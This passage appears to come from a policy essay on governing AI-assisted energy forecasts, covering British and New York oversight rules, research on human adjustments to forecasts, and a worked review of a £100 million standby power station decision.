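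Finally, Green puts the burden of proof on those who want to use an algorithm, but unaided officials make bad forecasts too. If a model would halve the error but takes two years to approve, the public is left with worse forecasts for those two years. Secret tools can still be reviewed, since Green would accept approval by a democratically accountable body. For a conflict-warning tool, that could be a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

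None of this justifies the practice Green criticizes, in which a government adopts a tool first and then treats the reviewer as proof that the tool is safe. But the proposal works best alongside review of individual outputs.

### Quality assurance and public registers

British government analysts already follow rules that resemble parts of Green's proposal and apply to spreadsheets as well as AI. In 2012, errors in the transport department's modelling helped cause the collapse of the West Coast rail franchise award. A review of government models followed, and in 2015 the Treasury published the *Aqua Book*, its guidance on producing quality analysis.

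The *Aqua Book* asks for analysis that is repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective, open about uncertainty and robust. It has different people commission the analysis, carry it out and confirm that it was adequately checked, with the last role given to an assurer. It also asks for checking in proportion to the stakes. "Grounded in reality" would be the most useful principle for the 60 GW forecast, because it would lead somebody to compare the list of data centres with the buildings that exist. The guidance doesn't ask departments to show that their reviewers catch errors, and it doesn't give the public a say.

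Public registers deal with secrecy more directly. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives departments a common form for describing the tools they use. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, but *The Guardian* reported that November that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since. Departments have since published more records, including the one for Consult. The form includes a question about how people oversee the tool, but a department can answer that officials review the output. Readers would learn more if departments also reported how many planted errors those officials had caught.

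New York is taking an earlier step by finding out how its utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and disclose their AI policies, as Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The commission's definition of AI covers systems that make predictions or recommendations, so it includes demand forecasting. The commission will then compare the companies' procedures with accepted frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the companies must report twice a year.

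This inventory is only the beginning of an audit. A proper audit may be difficult. One expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. If that is right, a company that reports excellent review procedures would struggle to prove that anybody followed them. Saving the inputs, model version and output for every important forecast would be an easy first step.

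### The Reg Lab and the Yu review

In July 2026, Ofgem, the British energy regulator, held a workshop on using AI to support investment decisions, which are closer to policy advice than most cases researchers study. Companies tested real or hypothetical uses against Ofgem's guidance and discussed them with independent experts. The published findings, *AI Reg Lab* (2026), represent the participants' views, not Ofgem's policy.

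Participants agreed that people should remain accountable for investment decisions and that larger investments need stronger validation and oversight. They wanted companies to govern both the model's performance and how staff review, challenge, approve and record its recommendations. They thought nobody should rely on a recommendation for a major investment if it "cannot be explained or challenged". Of these two requirements, the ability to challenge a recommendation, for instance by rerunning the model with different inputs, is probably more valuable, because experiments suggest that an explanation alone does little to help people reject bad advice. The findings don't include any measurements of how well people challenged recommendations.

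In December 2025 the government commissioned *AI deployment in electricity networks* from Lucy Yu, its AI Champion for Clean Energy, and it published the report in September 2026. Yu calls for clear governance as systems become more autonomous and for faster use of AI tools that have already been shown to work. According to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), she recommends a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network. Such a centre could solve the small ministry's problem by running experiments that no single organisation could afford.

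There is also an economic argument for a shared centre. *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), which drew on about 80 survey responses and more than 40 expert discussions, found that the benefits of AI often go to the whole electricity system while individual organisations bear the costs and risks. It also warned that organisations unsure how to test and monitor AI may avoid it even when the technology is mature. Better institutional oversight could therefore lead to more automation.

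Yu also wants Britain to replace fixed worst-case rules with continuous assessments of risk, in grid operation by 2035 and in planning by 2036. This could be cheaper without being less safe, but it would make review harder. An official can easily check whether a country holds enough reserve to replace its largest power station, but to check whether the chance of a shortfall is below 5%, they would have to check the model that produced the estimate.

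### When people should leave the forecast alone

Supporters of automation can point to many forecasts that people make worse. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies whose staff could change the software's figures. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, but small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, apparently because staff were optimistic about sales.

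A plausible reason for this pattern is that people make large changes when they know something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when a number merely feels wrong. An energy analyst who takes 3 GW off the forecast because a group of data centres has been delayed is doing the first kind of thing. Changing 60 GW to 59.6 GW "to be realistic" is the second. (The bias might differ in energy, where forecasters may fear blackouts more than they hope for high demand.)

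Suppose a team makes 100 adjustments a year to daily demand forecasts. Twenty are large and each reduces the error by 0.6 GW, while 80 are small and each increases it by 0.1 GW. Together, the adjustments reduce the total error by 4 GW. Making only the large ones would reduce it by 12 GW with a fifth of the work. A grid operator can check whether its staff fit this pattern by saving each forecast before and after they change it and comparing both versions with actual demand.

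Political forecasting no longer looks like a safer place for human judgement. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with professional forecasters. The two groups were statistically tied on questions from May to August 2026, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

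These results make it hard to defend human review of conflict forecasts by arguing that experts predict better than machines. The contests compare people and machines working separately, so they don't show whether a professional would improve a bot's forecasts by reviewing them. In earlier experiments, when the AI was better at a task than the people were, people working with it usually did worse than the AI alone. The contests are also limited to questions that can be clearly answered within a reasonable time. Good results on hundreds of them justify some trust in a model on similar questions, but much less on whether a power system will keep running through the coldest evening in a decade.

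The case for automation is therefore strongest where forecasts are frequent and outcomes arrive quickly. Xinhua reports that Open Climate Fix's solar tool halved the system operator's forecasting errors. The tool updates so often that having an official approve each forecast would only add delay. People can still monitor its accuracy over weeks and switch to another method if it gets worse. Annual decisions produce too few outcomes to judge a tool this way, and an opponent in a security crisis may change tactics after a tool has passed its tests.

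### What a reviewer adds when the model predicts better

A government still has to decide how much risk to accept, however good its forecasts are. Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* describes a model built to set reserve levels for Britain's grid. Its developers estimate that it could save more than 300 MW of reserve in each half hour. Operators can see how much risk they are taking and change it at any time, and the model calculates how much reserve that level of risk requires. They can choose the level well without predicting demand better than the model does.

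People may also have information that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. If the professor has just broken a leg, a person should overrule the formula. But in *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that experts find too many such exceptions, so their overrides do more harm than good. A reviewer who overrides a model should therefore have to state the specific fact that the model lacks.

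Language models have narrowed this advantage because they can process news reports. A report of a steelworks closure might reach the model before it reaches the analyst. The analyst's remaining advantage is mostly unpublished information, such as a developer's private admission that a site will open late. A ministry can give the model that information too and rerun it, which is usually better than adjusting the answer by hand.

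Legality and responsibility don't depend on who predicts better. An AI tool can help a lawyer find a problem, but the law makes the minister responsible for making proper inquiries, and only a person can answer to Parliament. That is a good reason to name a responsible official, but not to have that official second-guess the peak demand forecast, since they can answer for trusting a well-tested model just as they answer for trusting a good engineer.

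### Reviewing the standby power station

Suppose a ministry must decide by mid-October whether to spend £100 million on a 2 GW standby station, and its forecasting model has passed its tests on earlier winters. Reviewers concentrate on the model's inputs and the spending decision, where people can add the most.

| When | Who | What they do | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Minister and economists | Decide how much it is worth to avoid a shortfall | 1 |
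| Early September | Two analysts | Each write a forecast before seeing the model's | 2 |
| Mid-September | The same analysts | Rerun the model without each main input and explain the gap | 4 |
| Mid-September | A modeller from another team | Run an older model and check the largest inputs at their source | 6 |
| Late September | Two sceptics from outside the team | Argue against the draft recommendation | 4 |
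| Early October | Senior official | Write the recommendation, with reasons for and against | 2 |
| Mid-October | Head of the department and minister | Approve or refuse the spending | 1 |

The minister first decides that avoiding a shortfall is worth £300 million. If the station lowers the chance of a shortfall by 38 percentage points, that reduction is worth 38% of £300 million, or £114 million. Setting the £300 million figure before anyone sees the forecast makes it harder to choose one that produces a preferred answer.

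The analysts write down estimates of 56 and 57 GW before the modellers reveal the model's forecast of 60 GW. When the analysts remove the new data centres, the forecast falls to 57 GW, so they know to check those sites. A modeller compares the developers' list with the network companies' list, site by site, and finds that half of the data-centre growth comes from duplicate entries. The corrected forecast is 58.5 GW. One of the sceptics then asks what would happen if none of the sites opened before spring.

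| Forecast peak | Reduction in the chance of a shortfall | Value of the station |
|---|---|---|
| 60 GW, as first presented | 38 points | £115 million |
| 58.5 GW, without the duplicates | 30 points | £89 million |
| 57 GW, if no new data centres open in time | 14 points | £41 million |

These figures assume a standard deviation of 2 GW and treat every shortfall as equally bad. A fuller calculation would give larger shortfalls more weight, which could change the result in a case as close as 58.5 GW. On the minister's stated terms, though, the station is no longer worth £100 million.

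The review takes 20 working days, or about £12,000 at £600 a day. Buying the station on the basis of the duplicated list would waste £11 million (£100 million minus £89 million). If one forecast in ten contains an error of that size and the review corrects a quarter of those errors, it saves an average of £275,000 a year. Delay may be a more serious problem than the expense. The station's owner has to keep staff and order fuel, and may raise the price or close the plant if the ministry isn't ready by the deadline, so the work starts in September. In a year when the contract cost £2 million, the ministry could sensibly skip the sceptics and the second model.

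The department's most senior official can say no in mid-October, before anyone signs or announces the contract. In Britain, this official is already the accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. If a proposal is poor value for money, the accounting officer can refuse to proceed without a written direction from the minister. The minister can still buy the station, perhaps for good reasons that the calculation left out, but the department then sends the written direction to the public auditor.
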